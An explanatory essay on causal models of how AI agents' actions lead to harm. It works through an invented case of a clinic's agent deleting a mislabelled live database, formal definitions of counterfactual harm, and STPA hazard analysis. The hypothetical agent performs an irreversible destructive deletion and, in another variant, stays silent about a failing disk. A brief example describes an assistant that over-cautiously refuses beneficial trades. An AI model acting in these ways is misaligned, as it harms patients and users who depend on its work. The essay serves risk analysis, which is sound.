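# Causal models of how an AI system's actions lead to harm

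## What a model of a harm pathway is

A causal model of harm describes how an AI system's action could lead, through intermediate events, to damage to people, organisations or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and worked out how they combine. Nuclear engineers can specify most of a reactor's failures in advance. This is much harder for an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to do things like run commands or send messages, because it may work in settings its developer has never seen.

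In an invented example, a clinic's AI agent maintains its booking database. Someone has mistakenly labelled the live database "test", and the agent orders its deletion during a routine clean-up. The clinic's rules send every deletion to a human reviewer, and this reviewer would approve it if asked. The backups don't help, either because they sit on the same storage volume as the database and are erased with it, or because they survive but were never tested and can't be restored. Staff try to reconstruct the appointments from letters and phone calls but don't finish in time, so patients miss treatment.

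Every step in this story is a statement that can be true or false, and each gets a letter.

| Letter | Statement | Place in the story | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The live database wrongly carries the label "test" | Cause of the action | A check of labels against actual use |
| M | The agent orders the deletion of the live database | The action | Trials of the agent on mislabelled databases |
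| G | The reviewer would approve a deletion if asked | Between action and harm | The reviewer's decisions on planted requests |
| S | The backups sit on the same volume, so the deletion erases them too | Between action and harm | An inspection of the storage set-up |
| U | Nobody has tested the backups, and they will not restore | Between action and harm | A restore drill |
| N | Staff cannot rebuild the bookings in time | Between action and harm | A timed exercise without the database |
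| H | Patients miss treatment | The harm | Clinical judgement on which appointments can wait |

G is deliberately worded as whether the reviewer would approve a deletion. That is a fact about the reviewer even on days when no request arrives, so the clinic can study it separately from the agent's behaviour.

### The basic terms

A harm is a bad outcome for people, organisations or the environment, measured against a stated baseline. In the clinic's case, the baseline is the treatment patients would have had if the agent had left the database alone. A risk source is a capability, permission or weakness that can contribute to harm but is not itself a harm. The clinic's risk sources include the agent's permission to delete, the wrong label and the untested backups, all of which could exist for years without hurting anyone.

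A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. In the clinic, the hazard is that no usable copy of the bookings exists. The staff might rebuild the bookings before anyone misses an appointment if this happens on a quiet holiday weekend, but they might not on a Monday morning with a full list, and then the hazard would lead to harm.

The harm pathway is the whole causal sequence from the agent's order to the missed treatment. An intermediate variable lies between the action and the harm, can take different values, and affects whether the harm occurs. In the clinic example, the intermediate variables are G, S, U and N. W comes before the action and is one of its causes.

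A causal graph is a diagram of such variables in which each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. The simplest graph of the clinic has an arrow from W to M, because the label is part of why the agent orders the deletion. It also has arrows from M, G, S, U and N to H. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that specifies how its causes determine it.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. With 1 for true and 0 for false, do(M = 0) could stand for taking away the agent's permission to delete. This differs from observing that the agent ordered no deletion. A wrong label makes a deletion order more likely, so a month without one is some evidence that the label is right. But a month in which the agent had no power to delete is no evidence about the label. Moving the backups to a separate volume is another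 intervention, do(S = 0). It closes one route to the harm but leaves another open, since a backup that survives is useless if nobody can restore it.

Authors disagree about the word "hazard". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the source of risk and treats a model's measured capabilities as proxies for that source. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which capabilities are one of four categories of a "hazard space". Here a capability is a risk source, and "hazard" keeps the meaning given above. This choice affects which causes an analyst is likely to examine. An analyst who starts from the hazard, in this case the clinic having no usable copy of its bookings, will look at every way it could arise, including a disk failure that involves no AI. One who starts from the model's capabilities is more likely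 to consider only the ways the model could cause it.

### The map and the numbers

Risk modelling has two parts, which Touzet and colleagues call scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Jackson and colleagues use the same division. International standards differ in how they define risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties it to the probability and severity of harm, which is the meaning that fits a harm pathway.

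According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions already in place, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. A barrier is a safeguard meant to stop a pathway or limit the harm at its end, such as the clinic's reviewer or its backups. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that the steps should be discrete and measurable. "The reviewer would approve a deletion if asked" meets this requirement because someone can check it, but "The agent causes data loss" does not.

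The map has to come first because it determines which numbers are needed. Suppose the clinic wants the probability that its reviewer approves a bad deletion. It needs to know how often the reviewer approves bad deletions when the database is labeled "test". The reviewer's overall record is the wrong figure if most bad requests in it were easy to spot, but nobody would think to look for the right one unless the map included the label. Touzet and colleagues explain that the scenario defines the relationships between events, and without those there are no conditional probabilities to calculate. They also hold that a scenario without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They spend most of their paper arguing for adding numbers to the map, but warn that people trust figures too readily when they look precise.

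Some models of harm pathways are not quantitative, but they are still useful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term "risk pathway modeling" to mean a map of pathways rather than a quantitative model. For each risk, it lists the hazard, the event, the consequence and the other risk sources in an example scenario.

A graph makes assumptions visible, so others can dispute them. If the reviewer's approval screen also shows the word "test", the wrong label misleads the reviewer as well as the agent, and the graph needs a second arrow, from W to G. Leaving out that arrow means assuming that the reviewer judges independently of the label. A written account of the clinic's safeguards ("all deletions require human approval") would contain the same assumption, but few readers would notice it.

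It also shows which evidence is missing. The last column of the table lists seven different kinds of evidence, and a clinic that bought its agent because of a benchmark result has at most part of what it needs for M. The wider field has a similar imbalance. Touzet and colleagues write that public attempts at risk estimation mostly stop at measuring what models can do, and that the choice of what to quantify has depended more on which measurements were available than on any causal scenario. They expect risk modelling to show which benchmarks and evaluations are missing or inadequate.

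Finally, the map shows which part of the model each new test result affects. A failed restore drill changes what the clinic believes about U but not M. A new version of the agent means the clinic has to reassess M, but the storage inspection still supports S. Without the map, someone would have to decide afresh each time whether a result makes the whole arrangement "safer". The map may still be wrong, because an event that nobody thought of has no letter or evidence column, and nothing on the map reveals that it is missing.

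### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

AI developers commonly report how well a model performs on tests of a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk and that its score is an input to a risk model, so a high score should not be read as high risk. The risk model's output has to be stated in terms of harm and likelihood, and the percentage of tasks solved measures neither.

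Two clinics run the same agent, so the agent's score is the same in both. One clinic keeps its backups on a separate volume and restores them every month as a drill. The other is the clinic in the story. The probability that patients miss treatment differs greatly between the two, but the score doesn't reflect this because S and U are facts about the clinics.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A more capable agent might notice that a supposed test database is receiving real bookings and leave it alone, which lowers the chance of M. But a clinic may also give a more capable agent wider permissions and have a person check less of its work, which raises that chance. We can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger. Touzet and colleagues also mention in passing that success on a benchmark probably reflects several capabilities at once, so it may be unclear which of them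 the score measures.

Capability scores still matter, since M depends on them and they are among the few things a developer can measure before release. To get from scores to risk, Campos and colleagues propose thresholds on measurable signals, each paired with a required level of protection, and use a risk model to link the two. In their example, surveyed experts would say which cybersecurity task a language model must be able to do before it adds ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company. The task result is informative about risk only once someone has described the steps from the task to the malware.

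### Risk modelling and threat modelling

Many writers call the same activity "threat modelling". In cybersecurity, that term is narrower and implies that somebody is trying to cause the harm. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat threat modelling as a sub-category of risk modelling, but note that some sources, including the US standards body NIST, also count threats that have no adversary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the wider term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

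Nobody in the clinic example wants the bookings to be lost, so an analyst who began by asking who would attack the clinic would miss the pathway.

The two kinds of model can also need different structures. If an attacker changes the label on purpose, W represents a choice rather than a clerical slip that happens at a steady rate. That choice may depend on S and U, since an attacker gains most where the backups are weakest. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a system. A hundred failed attempts shape the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

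### Who asks for such models

The most explicit demand comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models that many other products run on, and adds further duties for the most advanced of them, those with "systemic risk". Providers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security separates modelling how harm could occur from estimating its probability and severity. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk. Under Measure 3.3, they use those scenarios to model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". Measure 3.4 covers the estimates, which can be qualitative scores such as "moderate". Before placing an AI model on the market, signatories must send the Commission's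 AI Office a report that describes the results of the risk modelling and explains their assumptions about how others will use the AI model and build it into AI systems.

The chapter's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Its "systemic risk sources" include a model's capabilities, its access to tools and the level of human oversight, which matches the usage adopted here. The glossary is much vaguer about the standard of work, describing the state of the art only as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. Neither the glossary nor Measure 3.3 names a modelling method. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what would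 qualify as state of the art.

Meta states in its safety framework that it maps the causal pathways that could produce a catastrophic outcome. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such documents, finds this too coarse and calls for the individual steps of each pathway. Either level of detail could pass as "risk modelling", but only the individual steps would give an outsider something to check.

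The Code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the duties behind it are law, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The first formal requests for information went out in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, those on safety concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.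 They did not include risk modelling, so it is unclear how strictly the AI Office will read Measure 3.3.

These modelling duties fall on the developer of the model inside the clinic's agent, not on the clinic, and only if that model is among the most advanced. The chapter's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would qualify. Such a developer can test what its model does with a mislabelled database, but it cannot inspect every customer's storage, so it has to rely on assumptions about its customers for S, U and N.

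## Deciding which harms, actions and comparisons to model

Before drawing a causal graph, an analyst has to decide whose losses count, what to include in the system, which of its actions to model and over what period. These decisions determine which variables the graph needs. The analyst also has to choose a baseline, which determines what counts as harm. Researchers disagree about how to choose it.

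### Setting the scope

The clinic's table lists one harm, H: patients miss treatment. If staff work through a weekend and rebuild the bookings in time, H is false, but the staff have lost their weekend and the clinic has to pay overtime. An analyst who cares only about patients can model only H, while one who works for the clinic's insurer needs a variable for cost. The choice of harm also affects the unit of measurement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in US dollars, which would be an awkward unit for missed treatment.

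If each of n people has some probability of losing one unit of well-being, the obvious total is the sum of those probabilities, p₁ + … + pₙ. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out that this assumes one person's unit is worth the same as another's. It also ignores who bears the harm. A policy that is certain to hurt one particular person has the same total as one that gives everyone a 1/n chance of being hurt, yet many people find the first more troubling. Many are also more troubled when a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 and all of them belong to one poor minority. One remedy is to weight the probabilities to match how people respond to them, but people ignore small probabilities in some cases and exaggerate them in others, so a single weighting won't always fit. A simpler precaution for the clinic is to use one variable for harm to dialysis patients,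 who can't wait, and another for harm to people due for a check-up.

The analyst next chooses the system boundary, which separates the variables that have an equation in the structural causal model from those that take their values from outside it. If the clinic's analyst draws the boundary around the AI model alone, the only variable to explain is M, the agent's deletion order. Including the agent's tools and data adds the label (W) and the state of the backups (S and U). Including the operators adds the reviewer (G) and the staff who rebuild the bookings (N). The widest boundary also includes the outside world, such as a neighbouring hospital that could prevent H by treating the clinic's patients.

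An analyst has to make assumptions about anything the model leaves out. If it leaves out the reviewer, for example, the analyst still has to assume what the reviewer would do, and can't use the model to compare a better reviewer with a better backup. So it makes sense to include whatever the clinic could change, as well as anything that influences two variables already in the graph.

The model also has to include the alternatives to the action taken, because harm depends on a comparison with what else the agent could have done. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Its manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react, so the software had only two options, the fence or a worse collision, and the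 fence was the better choice. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If he is right, a model with "alert the driver" as a third option shows that the car chose something worse for him than it had to. Similarly, if the clinic's analyst gives the agent only the options "order the deletion" and "do nothing", the model can't show whether the agent should have asked someone what the database was for.

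The last decision about scope is how long a period to model. Murray and colleagues use one year. The clinic's agent has many chances to delete the wrong database over a year of routine clean-ups, but only one in a single night. The period also limits which consequences count, since a missed appointment may not damage a patient's health until months later. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market.

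### Picking a few scenarios

Even a narrow scope leaves far more scenarios than anyone can model. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by its actor, target and "vector" (the method of attack), and they recommend using established lists for each. Their actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Their targets are the sectors that US and UK agencies class as critical infrastructure, and their vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. The three lists give 560 combinations.

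They cut this number down in two stages. First they favour scenarios that have been common in the past and remove implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target. Then they check that the remaining set reflects the ways language models help attackers. A model can make an attacker more skilled, allow more attacks, or make possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. They have cybersecurity experts review the choices. They admit the bias towards historically common scenarios, but think it may be justified over 12 months because new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk.

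The clinic's accident has no attacker, so "actor" and "method of attack" don't apply directly. Wisakanto and colleagues start instead from a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but warn that the choice of scenarios can be overwhelming. A simpler option for the clinic is to keep the three-part description and replace the parts that assume intent.

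| If someone intends the harm | If nobody does | Examples for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The task that starts the sequence | Clean-up, software update, moving data |
| Target | Something people depend on | Live bookings, past bookings, contact details |
| Method of attack | The kind of mistake | Wrong object, wrong moment, more than the task required |

This gives 27 combinations, including the clinic's case, in which a clean-up affects the live bookings because the agent picks the wrong object. Some of the others are easy to drop, such as a badly timed update to past bookings, which is unlikely to make anyone miss treatment because nobody needs those records urgently. Others can share a scenario. For example, one model can represent both an order to overwrite the database and an order to delete it if the same reviewer must approve both and recovery depends on the same backups.

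Murray and colleagues estimate the frequency of attacks by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year. For accidents, the analyst can instead use the number of agents and the number of tasks each performs. Murray and colleagues find that reports of AI incidents are still too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, so the clinic's own record of near misses may be the best evidence it has.

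### Harm compared with a default action

An agent's action harms someone, on the most widely accepted view, if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome that followed. Let ā be a default action, such as leaving the database alone, and let Y(ā) be the outcome that would have followed it. The person's utility, a number for how well off they are, is u. The harm is then

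h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, u(ā, x, y′) − u(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have produced. The first factor is the probability of that outcome, given everything the analyst knows about what actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. The harm is therefore the expected shortfall in utility against the default.

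Suppose a patient's utility is 1 if treated and 0 if not. If the patient missed treatment after the agent's deletion and would certainly have had it otherwise, the harm is 1. If the patient was stuck abroad and would have missed the appointment anyway, the harm is 0. If the analyst isn't sure which is true, the expected harm is between 0 and 1.

The analyst needs a structural causal model to find the probability. They work out which background conditions fit what happened, switch the action to ā while keeping those conditions, and recalculate the outcome. For a forecast, they average the harm over all the outcomes the action might have.

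Outcome statistics can't replace this calculation. Richens and colleagues show this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate. But compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have survived without it.

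The 10% comes from multiplying the 20% who are allergic to Treatment 2 by the 50% who would recover untreated. This assumes that the allergy and natural recovery are independent. If everyone with the allergy would have recovered untreated, the harm would be 20%, and if none of them would have, it would be zero. The survival rates would be the same in all three cases, so an analyst who reports a figure for counterfactual harm has to defend the causal model behind it.

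Richens and colleagues also define benefit as the expected gain over the default. They prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points on average, so the average effect doesn't distinguish them. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10.

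The distinction can affect real decisions. Richens and colleagues used trial data to model the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

### Harm as the cause of a worse outcome

The rival account, from Beckers and colleagues, has two conditions for harm. The person must end up below a default utility, a level of well-being they could reasonably expect. The action, rather than some alternative, must also be an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one.

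An actual cause is something that in fact brought an outcome about. The simplest test, called "but-for", is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test, which lets the analyst hold some variables at their actual values while changing the action. This test can identify the action as a cause even when something else would have produced the same outcome without it.

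One way to measure the amount of harm is to take the utility of the better alternative outcome or the default utility, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of what happened. If several alternatives would have been better, the measure uses the one that gives the largest difference. Because the comparison is capped at the default, missing a windfall doesn't count as harm.

In *Quantifying Harm* Beckers and colleagues apply this to the two treatments.

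| | Patients who survive | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 1 now counts as harmful because Beckers and colleagues compare it with Treatment 2 as well as with no treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four in five aren't allergic to Treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so the figure for Treatment 1 is 16%. The figure for Treatment 2 is 20%, the share of patients it kills. That includes the 4% who would have died whatever the doctor did. A but-for test would exclude them and give 16% for Treatment 2 as well.

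Both sides agree that Treatment 2 is more harmful, but they disagree on whether Treatment 1 is harmful at all. Richens and colleagues argue that medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo or no treatment. If some patients would do better on another drug, doctors call the first one less effective for those patients, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues object to comparing each treatment only with doing nothing when the doctor could have chosen the other one. Their comparison seems fairer for judging a doctor who could have known which drug would work for which patient, but if nobody could have known, it sets a standard no doctor could meet.

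### If the disk would have failed anyway

Suppose the clinic's agent deletes the booking database at midnight, and the disk that holds it fails two hours later. The backups are on the same disk, so even if the agent had done nothing, the failure would have destroyed everything and patients would still have missed treatment.

The formula from Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero when the default is "leave the database alone", because the patients would have been no better off. This result is hard to accept if the question is what destroyed the bookings. Beckers and colleagues discuss the same problem with a man who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack caused his death even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

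One solution is to split the loss of the data into two variables, "the deletion destroyed the data" and "the disk failure destroyed the data". The second is false because the data were already gone when the disk failed. If the analyst holds it at false and removes the deletion, the data survive, so the deletion is an actual cause. If the default is that patients get their treatment, each patient who missed it suffers a harm of 1.

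Richens and colleagues can get the same answer with a second version of their measure, which counts only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. Here the analyst ignores the path by which the deletion stopped the disk failure from destroying the data, so the agent's "direct" harm is 1, while its "total" harm is still 0. Beckers and colleagues object that analysts can tailor the result by choosing which paths to count, and that nobody has given a principled way to choose them.

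Richens and colleagues reply that choosing the paths is part of defining the question, as it is in other causal research. They give two cases with identical equations. In one, a thief steals a dollar from a man, which stops a second thief from stealing two. In the other, someone shoots a captive dead to spare him death by torture. Many people would say that the thief harmed her victim but the shooter did not, so the equations alone can't settle whether an action was harmful. Beckers and colleagues could separate the cases by choosing different default utilities, which is how they explain disagreements about euthanasia, but the analyst has to make that choice too.

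Richens and colleagues also argue that the actual-cause test counts some harmless actions as harmful. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. With the second sniper's inaction held fixed, the rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision counts as harmful even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

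The best measure for the clinic depends on its purpose. When the clinic investigates the accident, it needs to know what destroyed the data, so actual causation or direct harm fits better. If it wants to know how many treatments it would save by removing the agent, it needs total harm. In a forecast of a year's risk, the measures will usually differ little, because a disk rarely fails on the same night as a mistaken deletion. They would differ more if something else regularly destroyed the same data.

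### If the agent fails to act

Now suppose the agent deletes nothing. During a clean-up it reads log messages showing that the disk is about to fail, but doesn't alert anyone. The disk fails and patients miss treatment.

According to Richens and colleagues, whether the agent's silence was harmful depends on the default action. If the default is silence, the harm is zero, because the analyst is comparing silence with itself. If the default is a warning that would have given staff time to copy the data, the silence was harmful. In their example, someone who decides not to give a friend golf clubs merely fails to benefit him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms him. By that reasoning, the clinic's agent harmed the patients if reporting disk faults was part of its job.

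Beckers and colleagues also allow a failure to act to be a cause, but in their account, whether it counts as harm depends on the default utility. They compare a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, with a waiter in a European country where customers don't usually tip. A customer who leaves nothing harms only the American waiter. The clinic's patients can expect their treatment, so the agent's silence harmed them if a warning would have saved the bookings.

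The two accounts give different verdicts if watching the disk was never the agent's job. Suppose a storage contractor knew that the disk was failing and ignored it. To say that the contractor harmed the patients, Beckers and colleagues have to set the default utility at "treated", but then the agent's silence counts as harm too. Richens and colleagues raise this objection with another version of the golf club example, in which owning a club would have scared off a robber. If the default is high enough for the robbery to count as harm, then not giving the club away also counts as harm.

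Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about defaults and about which options belong in the model, and see this flexibility as a strength. The agent could have warned someone, so it would be strange to leave "warn someone" out of its options to avoid the unwanted verdict. A default action is easier to work with here, because the clinic can state separately what it expects of the agent and of the contractor.

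Using a default action also has problems. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the standard drug is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the morally right action, so someone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug. This answers the objection, but it makes a report of zero harm meaningless unless the default is stated.

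A practical difference is that the actual-cause test requires searching through alternative actions and combinations of variables, which Richens and colleagues consider unworkable for most machine learning systems. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough that this won't matter. The clinic's model has seven true-or-false variables and so at most 128 combinations, which a computer can check easily.

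### Extra risk or total risk

When an organisation estimates risk, its choice of baseline often depends on whether it reports the risk that AI adds or the total risk. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how much language models add. They note that loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' control, has no comparable risk without AI, so the added risk is the total risk.

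Before the clinic had an agent, an administrator did the clean-ups and could also have been misled by a wrong label. The agent's extra risk is the difference between its risk of deleting the bookings and the administrator's. The clinic needs this figure to decide whether to use the agent. The total risk of losing the bookings also includes disk failures and anything else that could destroy them. The decision to pay for a separate backup volume depends on this total, because the volume would protect the bookings against both deletions and disk failures.

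Checking a system against a fixed safety limit also requires an estimate of its total risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight must occur less than once per billion flight hours. An aircraft can be safer than the previous model and still not meet that limit.

Extra risk is a net figure, so it can hide harm. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the administrator did, its extra risk is negative. But it may still delete some patients' bookings that the administrator would have kept, which leaves those patients worse off. The clinic can show this harm by reporting expected harm and expected benefit separately, as in the example of the two treatments.

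Total losses can be a poor measure of an agent's own performance. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an investment and is penalised for all variation in the return, including variation caused by the market. It never makes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, and if the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant penalised only for harm compared with leaving the investment alone doesn't behave this way.

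"Extra" can also mean two things. A clinic might compare its risk now with its risk before the agent arrived, or with what its risk would be now without the agent. Philosophers make a similar distinction between historical and counterfactual baselines for harm, and *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends the historical baseline over the more usual counterfactual one. The two comparisons give different answers if the clinic's old software was about to become unsafe. The risk might then have risen since the agent arrived but still be lower than it would be without the agent.

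Finally, the baseline can shift over time. If the clinic replaces its agent every year and always compares the new version with the last, each version may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Comparing every version with the same baseline, such as the administrator, would show the increase.

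## Finding hazards in control loops, components and capabilities

Once the clinic has decided what counts as harm, it has to find the hazards that could lead to it and what could cause each one. The mislabelled database is only one such cause. An analyst can look for others by examining who gives orders to whom and on what information, by asking how each component could fail, or by starting from what the AI system can do. An analyst who uses only one of these methods could easily miss some causes.

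### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as control problems, in which someone or something gives the wrong order for the situation, or gives the right order but it has the wrong effect. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast this with older methods, in which analysts split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. These methods work if the components are independent, behave the same alone as together, and don't influence each other through feedback loops. Systems that include software and people often don't meet these conditions.

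One of their examples comes from the coast of Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and couldn't drive ashore, even though no part of any car had failed. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.

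STPA starts with losses, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system value. The clinic's list might contain missed treatment and the cost of rebuilding the bookings. The analyst then writes down the hazards that could lead to these losses. Two are enough for the clinic:

- Hazard 1: The clinic has no usable copy of its bookings.
- Hazard 2: Staff are working from a list of bookings that is incomplete or out of date.

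"Backup failure" is a cause of a hazard, not a state of the whole system, so it doesn't belong on this list. "The database is unsafe" is too vague to help. "The agent can change the live database" could lead to a loss, but the clinic needs the agent to do this, just as an airline needs its aircraft to fly. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

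Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out. For example, the clinic must always have a usable copy of its bookings. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If no usable copy exists, staff must find out and rebuild the urgent bookings before those patients are due. Neither constraint includes a remedy, such as a separate backup volume, because naming one this early could stop the clinic from considering a better one.

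### The clinic's control structure

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Orders run down the page and feedback runs up. At the clinic, a manager sets the rules and permissions, the reviewer approves or refuses deletions, and the agent sends commands, with the database and its storage at the bottom. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls, and a way of choosing actions based on that picture. The agent's process model includes "this is a test database", which comes from the label.

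An arrow in the diagram means only that someone can send an order, not that the order arrives or that anyone follows it. The clinic's rule that the reviewer checks every deletion is drawn as an arrow, and the analyst examines later whether the checks are effective.

The diagram can already reveal missing information. For each controller's responsibility, the analyst identifies the information the controller needs to fulfil it and looks for feedback that would provide that information.

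| Controller | Responsibility | What it has to know | Feedback that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Delete only databases that nobody uses | Whether the database is in use | The time of the latest booking |
| Reviewer | Refuse deletions that would affect patients | What the database contains | A sample of its records on the approval screen |
| Manager | Keep a copy that staff can restore | Whether the backups restore | The result of a restore drill |

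In the story, the agent relies on the label, the reviewer may see only the agent's request, and the manager gets no warning that the backups won't restore.

Missing feedback can look like a faulty component. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to add the dip to the software rather than fit stronger pedals.

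### When "delete database" is unsafe

In the third step, the analyst asks when each order in the diagram would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call such an order an unsafe control action and distinguish four ways it can be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The agent's order "delete database" could be unsafe in all four ways.

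| How the order is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinic has moved to a new database, but the agent leaves the old one in place and some staff continue to book in it | 2 |
| Given | The agent orders the deletion of a database that holds live bookings | 1 |
| Too early | The agent orders the deletion of the old database before all the bookings have reached the new one | 2 |
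| Too late | The agent orders the deletion a week after the move, when staff have gone back to the old database because the new one is slow | 1 |
| Stopped too soon | The deletion of an old copy stops halfway, and the booking screen shows what is left as if it were the full list | 2 |
| Continued too long | A deletion of last year's bookings continues into next week's | 2 |

The "given" row is M, the order in the original story. The other rows are new, and none of them requires a wrong label.

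The last two rows apply only if the deletion takes time, for instance because the agent removes records in batches. If "delete database" is a single command that takes effect at once, the analyst marks them as not applicable. For a command with adjustable settings, the analyst also asks whether a setting was too high, too low or in the wrong direction. For example, a deletion might cover too wide a range of dates.

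Each entry has to describe the real circumstances in which the order is unsafe, not what the controller believes. "The agent orders the deletion of a database that it mistakes for a test database" is a faulty entry because it includes one cause of the order. An analyst who writes this is less likely to think of other causes, such as an agent that knows which database is live but types the wrong name.

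Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories are provably complete. This means every unsafe order fits into one of them, but the analyst may still miss some sets of circumstances. For example, someone has to know that staff return to an old database when the new one is slow.

The reviewer is supposed to stop bad deletions, but the analyst still records the "given" row. STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts include unsafe orders even when a safeguard should stop them. The clinic wouldn't want the agent to order such deletions even if the reviewer refused every one.

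The same questions apply to people. For example, the reviewer's refusal is unsafe if it arrives after the deadline at which the system treats silence as approval. Every unsafe order can also be restated as a requirement for its controller, such as "the agent must not order the deletion of a database that holds live bookings".

### From unsafe orders to loss scenarios

The final step explains how the hazards could come about. A loss scenario may describe why a controller would give an unsafe order. Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons, which suggest the following causes of M:

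- The computer that runs the agent fails and repeats an old command when it restarts.
- The agent's instructions tell it to delete everything labelled "test" without any further check.
- An administrator asks the agent for a deletion and gives the wrong database name.
- The agent's picture of the database is wrong.

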